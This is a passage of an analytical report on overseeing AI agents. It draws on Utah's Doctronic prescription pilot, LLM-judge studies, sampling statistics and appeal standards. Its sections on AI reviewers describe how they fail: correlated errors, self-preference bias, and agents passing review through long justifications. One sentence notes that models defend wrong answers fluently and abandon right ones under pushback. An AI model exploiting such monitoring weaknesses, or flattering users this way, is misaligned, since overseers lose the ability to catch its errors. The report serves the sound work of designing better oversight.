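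Other tests also show that models tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) puts the figure at 87%. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

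As models become more capable, their mistakes seem to become more similar. Kim and colleagues found this even among models with different developers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that removes the agreement two accurate models would show by chance.

Better models can make better reviewers even if their errors become more correlated. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and the correlation between their misses is 0.4. Both will miss 4.6% of errors. If newer versions each miss only 5% but the correlation rises to 0.6, both will miss 3.1%. That is still about twelve times the 0.25% a designer would expect if they assumed the misses were independent.

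### Models' preference for their own text

An AI reviewer may also approve of an answer because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 real questions from American doctors to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the gap compares rankings of the same answer, a model that writes good answers doesn't look biased just for ranking them highly.

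Hiding the models' names did not remove the preference, which was 0.09 places weaker when the researchers revealed the names. Having the judges score each answer on set criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, did not help either. The judges also ranked longer answers higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling in length, so an agent that writes long justifications might pass review more easily. Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so it is not yet clear whose rankings were closer to medical opinion.

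Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models and never let a model judge its own text. Judges still supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Familiar wording may explain much of this, because the effect shrank by 61% after accounting for how predictable the text was to each judge. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct more often than those of a more accurate Llama model.

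The evidence is mixed. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, leading models judged whether responses were acceptable and showed no strong tendency to favour those from their own model families. Yes-or-no safety judgements may leave less room for stylistic preference than rankings do, although Ansari and colleagues cite research that found self-preference with yes-or-no criteria too. None of these experiments had a model approve or reject a working agent's actions, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown.

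### Shared components and the errors that more reviewers cannot catch

Reliability engineers study how one event, such as a power cut, can disable several backup systems at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a model of these common-cause failures to AI review. An agent and its reviewers may share a model family, tools, or safeguards such as filters for harmful instructions. Each shared component has some chance of making all of them miss the same error.

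Let γ (gamma) be the chance that at least one shared component does this. If none does, each reviewer misses the error independently with probability q. With k reviewers:

share of errors that all miss = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves γ unchanged, so the share of missed errors can't fall below γ. If a shared model causes a joint miss for 3% of errors, and a shared tool and a shared safeguard each cause one for 1%, γ is about 4.9%. For example, a prescription agent might use image software to read pill bottle labels and pass the text to five reviewing models. If the software reads 50 mg as 5 mg, no reviewer can detect the mistake from that text, however different the five models are.

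The height of the floor is uncertain. Ghanem and Al-Bander start from the finding that nine judges were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors, the floor could be as high as 4.6%. But the same correlation could arise without any floor if some errors are harder for every reviewer to spot. The table compares these two explanations with fully independent reviewers.

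| Reviewers | All miss: independent errors | All miss: shared flaw | All miss: some errors are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | Almost none | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The last two columns match for one and two reviewers and first differ at the third. A designer who has only compared reviewers in pairs therefore can't tell whether adding more will help, and needs to test at least three on the same known errors.

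Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure comes from parameters they chose, not from an experiment. They assume that 90% of the reviewer's misses have a common cause with the agent's, so the reviewer catches 9.9% of the agent's errors, and that the team reports 60% of those, which gives 5.9%. Other values they consider give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out any errors the team finds by its own testing.

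### Combining different kinds of check

The simplest way to reduce shared errors is to use a reviewer from another model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by another developer's model raised the share to 56.7%.

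The gain may have come from the reviewers' ability rather than from the difference between models, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. Starting a fresh session, where the original model could not see the conversation in which it wrote the material, also made no significant difference. The experiment was small, and Song excluded some records of doubtful origin. Because the errors were planted, the test also provides little evidence of how well a model finds its own mistakes.

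Models from different companies can still make similar mistakes. In Kohli's study, the average correlation between models from different families was 0.39, only slightly below the 0.44 for models from the same family. The most similar pair, one model from Anthropic and one from Google, had a correlation of 0.60. A designer should therefore test several candidate reviewers on past cases where the agent was wrong, and choose the one that catches the most errors without too many false alarms. If a developer won't disclose which model its product uses, Ghanem and Al-Bander sensibly recommend assuming that the reviewer is not independent.

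An AI reviewer needs the original evidence, just as a human reviewer does, and should preferably get it separately from the agent. For a prescription renewal, the reviewer could get the dose from the pharmacy's records and the test results directly from the laboratory. For a payment, it could read the supplier's original invoice and the bank's record of the account. The operator should also not be able to change the records before the reviewer sees them.

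Checks that use no AI are especially valuable because they don't share a language model's blind spots. A drug-interaction database compares a new prescription with the patient's other medicines and gives the same answer every time. Before AI Consult, Penda used fixed rules to remind clinicians of treatment guidelines for common conditions. Within a year of Penda introducing these reminders and other improvements, the share of care that followed the guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. In one case during the 2025 study, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. A simple rule could have flagged the drug if the pregnancy was on record.

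Fixed rules have limits too. Penda's rules covered only some conditions and did little for the many other problems its clinicians saw. In accounting, a program that matches each invoice to an order and a delivery can reliably catch a duplicate invoice, but it cannot judge whether the company needed the goods. A rule also fails if it relies on the same faulty data as the agent, or if its author misunderstood the task in the same way as whoever set up the agent.

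People should handle what remains, including cases that no rule covers and those where the AI reviewer disagrees with the agent. How many people this takes depends largely on false alarms. Suppose an AI reviewer catches half of the 200 errors in 20,000 daily decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the 19,800 good ones. It would flag 1,090 cases a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 23 doctors, compared with 417 to check every decision. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would cut that to about six doctors, although a less sensitive reviewer would probably catch fewer errors.

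With the 5% false-alarm rate, another 100 errors a day would remain among the 18,910 decisions that both the agent and its AI reviewer had approved, so doctors would still need to check a random sample of those approvals.

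## How many cases to check and what agreement shows

The right sample size depends on how rare an error the operator needs to rule out. Utah's prescription pilot is a useful worked example because the state has published both the review plan and some early results.

### The review plan in Utah

Doctronic's agreement with the state, signed in October 2025, covers about 190 drugs and has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision after the fact. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

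Doctronic must also send the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy monthly figures on how often its doctors agree with the agent. The agreement lists "benchmarks" for this and other measures but gives no numbers for them, so outsiders cannot tell what result would keep the pilot in its first phase.

Later accounts of the phases differ. Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describe 250 prior reviews for each class of drug, instead of 250 patients in total. The drug list has at least nine classes, so this would require at least 2,250 prior reviews. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company samples 10% of cases, which would mean about 100 reviews where the signed agreement requires 1,000. The plan may have changed since the signing, but when accounts differ tenfold on the amount of checking, the public should be able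 to find out easily which is correct.

The pilot has moved slowly. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend it, largely because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The Associated Press reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but in August the pilot was still in its first phase. According to Nonalgorithmic, company data that journalists obtained from the state show that the agent completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September. Many of the others presumably failed an identity check, involved a drug not on the list or went to a doctor.

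Doctronic's own doctors produced the results published so far. Utah has begun an independent evaluation, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the new pilots would have outside evaluators. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are reviewing Doctronic's figures. Volunteers have no financial reason to please the company, but they may not have time to read many files.

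### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose the doctors review 250 renewals, one per patient, and find no serious errors. The agent might be very safe, or it might make serious errors at a modest rate and have been lucky. If its true error rate is r, then:

chance of no errors in n cases = (1 − r)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1.2%, the chance of 250 clean cases in a row is about 5%. By the usual convention, a clean run therefore rules out rates above 1.2% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out anything lower. A shortcut called the "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer:

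highest rate still plausible ≈ 3 / n

After 1,250 clean cases, the limit falls to 0.24%. At that rate, an agent making 20,000 decisions a day, as in the earlier examples, would still make 48 serious errors a day, compared with 240 at 1.2%. One serious error among the 1,250 cases would raise the limit to 0.38%, and two would raise it to 0.5%.

Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), scientists at Doctronic, reported a limit of this kind in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*. They found no invented diagnoses or unsupported treatment plans in 500 telehealth consultations and gave 0.7% as the highest plausible rate, close to the 0.6% that the rule of three gives.

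The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error and that the agent stays the same. If reviewers notice only 60% of serious errors, the limits rise to 2% after 250 cases and 0.4% after 1,250. If Doctronic changed the agent after the first phase, only the next 1,000 cases would count as evidence about the new version.

Repeat customers also weaken the evidence. The company's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than three renewals for different patients, because one misunderstanding about that patient's kidneys could make all three wrong.

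### 250 patients and 190 drugs

With 250 patients and 190 drugs, there are about 1.3 patients per drug. If each patient renewed one drug and every drug were equally popular, about 51 of the 190 drugs would not come up. Real requests cluster on a few common drugs, so the number of untested drugs would probably be higher. After all 1,250 patients, the average would still be below seven per drug.

This matters because some of the listed drugs are much riskier than others. They include melatonin and vitamin D, but also apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting and can cause dangerous bleeding. If requests were spread evenly across the list, about four of the first 250 patients would be taking one of those three, and four correct renewals would not rule out a 50% error rate with these drugs.

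The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes extra safeguards for these drugs. The agent would ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and refer the patient to a doctor if she reported any. The first supply would last 30 days, and she would have to see a doctor at around day 90. The memo also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For rare, high-risk drugs, measures like these protect patients better than checking a general sample, which may contain hardly any cases involving them.

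Lowering the limit to 1.2% for each drug would take 250 clean cases per drug, or 47,500 in total. That is probably unnecessary, since a misread label is much the same problem whatever the drug. A designer could group drugs by their likely harm, such as bleeding or kidney damage, and set a minimum number of reviews for each group.

### What a monthly sample catches

In the third phase, most renewals would go out without any doctor looking at them. If doctors review a randomly chosen share s of the cases, and the agent makes k harmful errors, then:

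chance that the sample includes at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

The table is for an agent assumed to make ten harmful errors a month. The last column shows how many harmful errors the agent would make before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Share reviewed | Chance of including at least one of the month's ten errors | Harmful errors before a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
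| 5% | 40% | 58 |
| 10% | 65% | 28 |
| 20% | 89% | 13 |
| 26% | 95% | 10 |

At the bottom of Utah's range, nearly six months could pass before a reviewer saw a harmful error, and the reviewer would then have to recognise it.

A fixed percentage is also a poor way to decide how many cases to check, because the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number reviewed. The agent completed fewer than 67 renewals a month on average, so a 5% to 10% sample would be three to seven cases. If an agent made 20,000 decisions a day, reviewers checking 5% would see 1,000 cases a day, enough to reveal even a one-in-a-thousand error within days. Utah's percentage would therefore provide the weakest check while the service was small and new. A minimum number of cases per month, plus a percentage, would avoid this.

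### Random and targeted samples

As the pathology studies showed, reviewers find more errors per hour when they concentrate on difficult cases. But they can't estimate the agent's overall error rate from a targeted sample, because they picked cases the agent was unusually likely to get wrong.

Suppose an agent renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month, ten of the renewals are harmful, and doctors have time to check 100. A risk score marks 200 renewals as high-risk, including six of the ten harmful ones. The doctors could choose their 100 cases in several ways.

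| How doctors choose 100 cases | Errors they can expect to see | Chance of seeing at least one | Can they estimate the overall error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 1.0 | 65% | Yes |
| All from the high-risk group | 3.0 | 98% | No |
| 70 high-risk, 30 from the rest | 2.25 | 94% | Yes, with weighting |

The mixed sample seems best here because it finds more than twice as many errors as the random one and can still reveal a problem that the risk score misses. To estimate the total number of errors, an analyst counts each error found in the high-risk group as about 2.9 errors (200 ÷ 70) and each one found in the low-risk group as about 27 (800 ÷ 30). Because one extra error in the low-risk group adds about 27 to the total, the estimate will vary a lot from month to month, so it's better to pool several months.

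In Utah, the high-risk group could include renewals of blood thinners, renewals for patients whose medical records the agent could not obtain, and all renewals soon after a software change. The evaluator, rather than Doctronic, should choose the cases, and only after the agent has made its decisions.

### When to stop checking everything

The English law firm Garfield AI also has to decide when to move to checking only samples of its system's output. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised the firm. The client must approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. The firm's co-founder, Philip Young, said he was checking every output at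 first and planned to move to samples later.

Relying on the client's approval is understandable, since a solicitor's time would soon cost more than a small debt is worth. But that approval is a weak check on some mistakes. A client has little reason to object if the system overstates what the debtor owes, and a debtor who ignores the papers can lose without any judge examining the claim. A sample of Garfield's work should therefore include plenty of cases in which the debtor never replied.

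The operator can use the cost rule from the earlier section to judge when such a move makes sense. In that example, prior review cost $65 a case, and reviewers corrected 60% of errors that cost $20,000 each, an average saving of $12,000 per error. Review therefore costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.54% (65 ÷ 12,000). The operator needs enough clean cases to show that the rate is that low.

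| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed if reviewers notice every error | Clean cases needed if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 250 | 417 |
| 0.54% | About 550 | About 920 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 |

By this standard, Utah's first phase is too short even if nothing goes wrong, but the first two phases together would be long enough. If misusing a drug could kill someone, the potential loss is much larger than $20,000, so that drug would need one of the lower rows. The operator should choose the row before the reviews begin, and return to full checks whenever a sample contains a serious error that nobody can explain.

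### The published agreement figures

In May 2026 the state published Doctronic's results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

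The data sheet also gives a higher figure: at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The second doctor reviewed the cases the first had not approved. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has publicly described this as 97% agreement with human doctors.

The second review could only raise the agreement rate. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91 and questioned nine. The second doctor saw only those nine and approved six. Nobody rechecked the 91 approvals, though a second doctor might have disagreed with some of them.

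Second doctors questioned three of the nine renewals they saw. If they question renewals as often as first doctors do, in nine cases out of 100, they would have questioned roughly six more among the 91 they did not see. Both doctors would then have approved about 85 of the 100. The same evidence could be reported as 97% approval if one doctor's approval is enough, or about 85% if both must approve.

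Hayat and colleagues used a similar procedure in the company's earlier study. An AI judge compared the agent's diagnoses with those of human clinicians and found that 81% matched. A doctor then reviewed the 97 cases the judge had marked as mismatches and decided that 36 were matches. They report no such review of the cases the judge had marked as matches. The clinicians had also received the agent's notes before seeing the patient, so some of the agreement may be due to anchoring.

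The remedy is cheap. The second doctor should receive a random selection of agreements mixed in with the disagreements, without knowing which are which.

### Agreement beyond chance

Doctors agreed with 91% of the cases in the larger group, which made up 72% of the total, and 69% of those in the smaller group, which made up the other 28%. Combining these published percentages gives an overall agreement rate of about 85%. The table shows the same results per 100 cases.

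| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| Agent escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

This assumes that doctors who asked for more information would not renew yet, that those who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed, and that the 69% applies to all the escalations.

An agreement rate of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because most requests deserve approval. Software that recommended every renewal without reading anything would agree with the doctors 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

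kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own approval rate but approved at random. Here that is 0.72 × 0.742 + 0.28 × 0.258, or about 0.61. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), which is coincidentally also about 0.61. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A popular scale labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but the labels are arbitrary and were not designed for prescriptions. Using the 97% figure instead of the 91% would raise kappa to 0.71, even though the agent's decisions would be the same.

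Kappa also gives all disagreements the same weight. The 8.7 unnecessary escalations take up some of patients' time, while the 6.5 questionable renewals could hurt them. Suppose Doctronic tuned the agent so that it also approved all 8.7 cases it had escalated needlessly and three of the 19.3 it had been right to escalate. Agreement would rise from 85% to about 90%, and kappa from 0.61 to 0.72. But questionable renewals would rise by almost half, from 6.5 to 9.5 per 100.

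The state seems aware of the danger. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, it welcomes overcaution in a new system and says "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. A reviewer should still report the two kinds of disagreement separately and set a limit on the harmful kind.

### Whether doctors agree with each other

No agent can agree with every doctor, because doctors disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, uses this point to defend the pilot. It reports that clinicians agree with the AI's recommendations as often as they agree with one another, but it gives no figures.

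The published results allow a rough test of the state's claim. If first and second doctors question renewals equally often, as assumed earlier, both would approve 85 out of 100 recommended renewals and both would question another three. They would then agree with each other in 88 cases, compared with 91 in which a doctor agreed with the agent. On this estimate, the claim holds for recommended renewals.

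This estimate is shaky, though, because the second doctors saw only cases that a colleague had already questioned, and they may have known that. There are no comparable figures for escalations, where doctors disagreed with the agent much more often.

Matching the rate at which the doctors agree with each other would also be a low standard if they agreed mainly because most renewals are easy. In the same estimate, the kappa between two doctors is only about 0.27, so they would often question different cases. Some of those differences may come from personal preference, and others may be mistakes by one of the doctors.

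Cases are more worrying when both doctors disagree with the agent. Nonalgorithmic reports that this happened in 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns. If the doctors had reviewed about 600 renewals by then, the rate would be about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2% to 3.7%. The actual number of reviews could be lower or higher.

These were not necessarily serious errors. In the pilot's first months, Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If evaluators decided that even a few of the 13 were serious, the 1.2% limit would not apply, because it assumes no serious errors.

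A better test would give the same random cases to two doctors who cannot see the agent's answer or each other's. The evaluators could then compare how often the doctors agree with each other and with the agent, and count the cases in which the doctors agree with each other but not with the agent. Volunteers could do this for a few hundred cases. At ten minutes per reading, two readings of 300 cases would take 100 hours, or ten hours for each of the ten volunteers.

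### What agreement cannot show

A doctor and an agent can agree and both be wrong. Utah's design makes this more likely, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about a recent fall, both would miss that a blood thinner had become more dangerous.

According to the memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, an agent with only pharmacy records and the patient's answers may miss recent laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses that the patient doesn't mention, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The drug list in the signed agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that patients need blood tests to use safely, even though the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the memo.

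The memo defends the pilot by arguing that ordinary renewals often aren't much better informed. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from their own records. The comparison is fair, although the memo concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either. Evaluators could learn a lot by obtaining the full records for a sample of approved renewals and asking doctors whether they would still approve them.

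Agreement also doesn't measure what happened to the patients. The company reports no adverse events, but while doctors review every renewal in advance, that record reflects their work as well as the agent's. Doctronic must tell the state about harmful outcomes only when it becomes aware of them, and a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never think to tell the website that renewed her prescription. The company will survey its customers in the third phase, but its agreement with the state describes these surveys as measuring satisfaction.

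Following up patients would be more informative but much slower. Suppose 1% of patients normally go to hospital within three months of a renewal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 patients who used the agent and as many who renewed in the usual way. At fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, the pilot would take more than nine years to reach that number. The groups would also have to be similar, but people who choose an AI service may differ from those who see a doctor. Follow-up should therefore begin now and continue after the service expands, when doctors will read far fewer of the cases.

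## Settling disagreements and hearing appeals

When a reviewer disagrees with an AI agent, only one answer can take effect. The operator should decide how to settle these disagreements before any arise, because anyone who picks a method afterwards already knows whose answer it will favour. If the person affected appeals the result, whoever hears the appeal has to decide how much weight to give the original decision.

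### Four ways to settle a disagreement

When two readers disagree, the senior one can decide, the two can discuss the case, a third reader can break the tie, or somebody can collect more evidence. Each method leads to a different balance between missed errors and false alarms.

Suppose an AI agent and a doctor separately judge the same 10,000 prescription requests, of which 100 are unsafe. Each approves 20% of the unsafe requests and objects to 5% of the safe ones, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about roughly 970 requests.

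| Rule for disagreements | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either objects | 4 | 965 |
| Refuse only if both object | 36 | 25 |
| The doctor always decides | 20 | 495 |
| An equally accurate third reader decides | 10 | 72 |
| A test that is wrong 2% of the time decides | 5 | 44 |

Any method that changes only the cases where the agent and the doctor disagree gives results between those in the first two rows. Four unsafe requests get through under every rule because the agent and the doctor both approved them.

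If the senior person is one of the two who disagree, her answer stands. The results are the same as if she had worked alone, unless the second opinion changes her mind.

Discussion works well when one side has noticed something the other overlooked, such as an allergy in an old record, but it can also let the more confident side decide. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's unit chief had doubts about the fingerprint but accepted his colleague's explanation. Discussing a case with the agent is also risky because a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer and may abandon a right one when the user pushes back.

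A third reader greatly reduces false alarms, but reviewing the 970 disputed cases at ten minutes each would take her about 160 hours. She should not know which answer came from the agent. If she sees only disputed cases, her verdicts can't show how often the agent is right overall, the same problem that arose with Utah's second physician.

Gathering more evidence gives the best results in the table because the test is more accurate than any of the readers. Where no such test exists, the designer must decide which mistake is worse. Refusing whenever either side objects makes sense for a drug that could kill the patient, provided somebody resolves the refusals quickly. Requiring both to agree is better when the action itself, such as accusing a customer of fraud, does the damage.

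### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

The choice becomes harder if the reviewer is the weaker judge. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question an AI system is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, again with unrelated errors. Out of 100 cases:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

The doctor and the AI disagree in 34 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 27 of them. If the doctor overrode the AI every time they disagreed, this would correct seven errors and introduce 27, lowering accuracy from 90% to 70%. If the AI's answer always stood, accuracy would stay at 90% and there would be no reason to pay for the doctor's review.

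Her disagreement is still informative, because the AI is wrong in 21% of the cases where she disagrees and under 5% of those where she agrees, compared with 10% overall. A disagreement should prompt someone to get more information, for example by ordering a blood test or calling the patient. If that settled 95% of the disputes correctly, overall accuracy would rise to about 95%. In the earlier cost example, an uncorrected error cost $20,000, so a 21% chance of one would justify spending up to about $4,100 to find out whether the AI was wrong.

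A third reader, or any other tiebreaker, improves on the AI only if it is right in more than 79% of the disputed cases. If a third reader who was also right 70% of the time settled the 34 disputes, overall accuracy would be about 87%, lower than the AI's own.

The AI is more likely to be right in a disagreement if it and the doctor tend to be wrong in the same cases. If both were wrong in six cases out of 100 instead of three, the AI would be right in 24 of the 28 disagreements, or 86%. But a doctor's average accuracy is a poor guide when she knows something the AI doesn't. If she can name a specific fact, such as a pregnancy missing from the record, she should be able to stop the prescription at once.

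Gaps this large already exist in tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in Science on 22 October, of a system called MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be the correct one in about 90% of the hard cases where only one of them was right, and in about 82% of such emergency cases. Both would be wrong in about 11% of cases in each set, so they could disagree and both be wrong.

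The study is weaker evidence about hospitals. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it did not establish patient outcomes, and a hospital study is still to come. Hospitals would normally give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, so the generalists' 36% probably understates what a hospital can do. A separate study of actual patients' cases from a Boston emergency department offers a fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller but still large. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis. The model worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see signs such as a grey complexion.

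### How much an appeal body should defer

Appeal courts have long had to decide when to replace another judge's answer with their own. In American federal courts, how much they defer to that judge depends on the kind of question.

| Question | Standard of review | When the appeal court overturns |
|---|---|---|
| What the law means | Fresh review ("de novo") | When it reads the law differently |
| What happened | "Clear error" | When it is firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake |
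| How to use a judge's discretion, such as whether to allow late evidence | "Abuse of discretion" | When the choice was outside the reasonable range |

An appeal judge must let a reasonable finding of fact stand, even if they would have weighed the evidence differently. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court reasoned that the trial judge has watched the witnesses, has experience of finding facts, and has already heard the parties argue them at length. Repeating that work on appeal would take a lot of court resources and probably add little accuracy. Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh because the law should mean the same for everyone, and because several appeal judges have more time to study it. They defer to the trial judge on matters of discretion because such questions can have more than one acceptable answer, and the trial judge knows the case best.

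Most of the reasons for deferring to a decision-maker's findings of fact are weaker when an AI agent made them. If the agent decided from documents, the appeal reviewer can read everything it saw, and if it interviewed the patient by text, there is a complete transcript. A litigant has also already had a court hear her evidence, whereas someone refused by an agent may never have had a person consider hers. The first appeal against an agent's refusal should therefore be a full hearing, not a search for obvious mistakes.

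Experience is a better argument for deferring to an agent, because some agents are more accurate than the people who review them. But an agent's accuracy can be measured, so reviewers should defer to it only on the kinds of case where independent tests show that it does better. Even then, its average score is likely to overstate its accuracy on appealed cases, since people tend to appeal when they think something has gone wrong.

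An appeal body has more reason to review legal questions afresh when the decision came from an agent than when it came from a judge. An agent that misreads an insurance rule may misapply it to every patient the rule covers, so the appeal body needs the power to reopen past decisions. Where a rule leaves room for discretion, an agent that makes the same choice thousands of times is in effect setting policy. The operator or regulator should set that policy openly instead of leaving it to the agent.

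A fresh review can still go wrong if the reviewer is less accurate than the agent. A doctor who is right 70% of the time, for example, will overturn many good decisions when starting again from the same file. An appeal body should therefore look for new evidence and treat the agent's finding as one piece of evidence, weighted by the agent's record in similar cases.

### The AI arbitrator

Courts defer to arbitrators even more than to trial judges. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, an American court can set aside an award for corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator's abuse of her powers, but generally not for an ordinary mistake of fact or law. So when the American Arbitration Association's AI system drafts an award, the human arbitrator who revises it is usually the last person who can correct such a mistake.

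The system is limited to documents-only construction cases with two parties. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* adds that the cases must be of low value and have no complex factual or legal issues, though the American Arbitration Association plans to extend the service to other industries and larger claims. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Association advertises savings of at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time (American Arbitration Association, 2025).

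The human arbitrator receives a proposed award with citations to the record, so she can compare each finding with the document behind it. The citations won't show her documents that the system overlooked. She has to read the submissions herself to find those, which reduces the advertised saving.

The parties have several chances to object before the award. Either can refuse the AI arbitrator at the start, which sends the dispute to ordinary arbitration. If both accept, they can review the system's summaries and analysis of the case. But the four steps that the American Arbitration Association lists do not include a chance to comment on the draft award. A builder who has corrected the system's misreading of his invoice may therefore not learn that it misapplied a contract clause until the award is final.

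Giving both sides a week to review the draft would help catch mistakes, because each has a strong reason to look for them in the parts that go against it. The losing side would probably try to reargue the whole case, so the arbitrator would need to limit comments to specific errors.

### Appeals against health insurers

Health insurance has a far larger appeal system, and insurers already use software in the decisions that people appeal. Under the Affordable Care Act, a patient whose private insurer refuses to pay for treatment first asks the insurer to reconsider. If it refuses again on medical grounds, she has four months to request an external review by an independent organisation. The reviewers normally have 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and the insurer must follow their decision.

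The insurer pays for the external review but does not freely choose the reviewer for each case. Some states assign reviewers at random, while many employers' plans rotate cases among at least three organisations they have hired. Random assignment resembles the Gujarat reform more closely, because a plan that hires its own reviewers can still replace a strict one.

Under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's traditional Medicare insurance for older and disabled Americans, an insurer that upholds its own refusal must send the case to an outside reviewer. The patient doesn't have to ask again. A patient whose rehabilitation coverage is about to end can use a faster route, but she normally has to apply by noon on the day before it stops.

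Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The insurers themselves, not external reviewers, decided most of the appeals.

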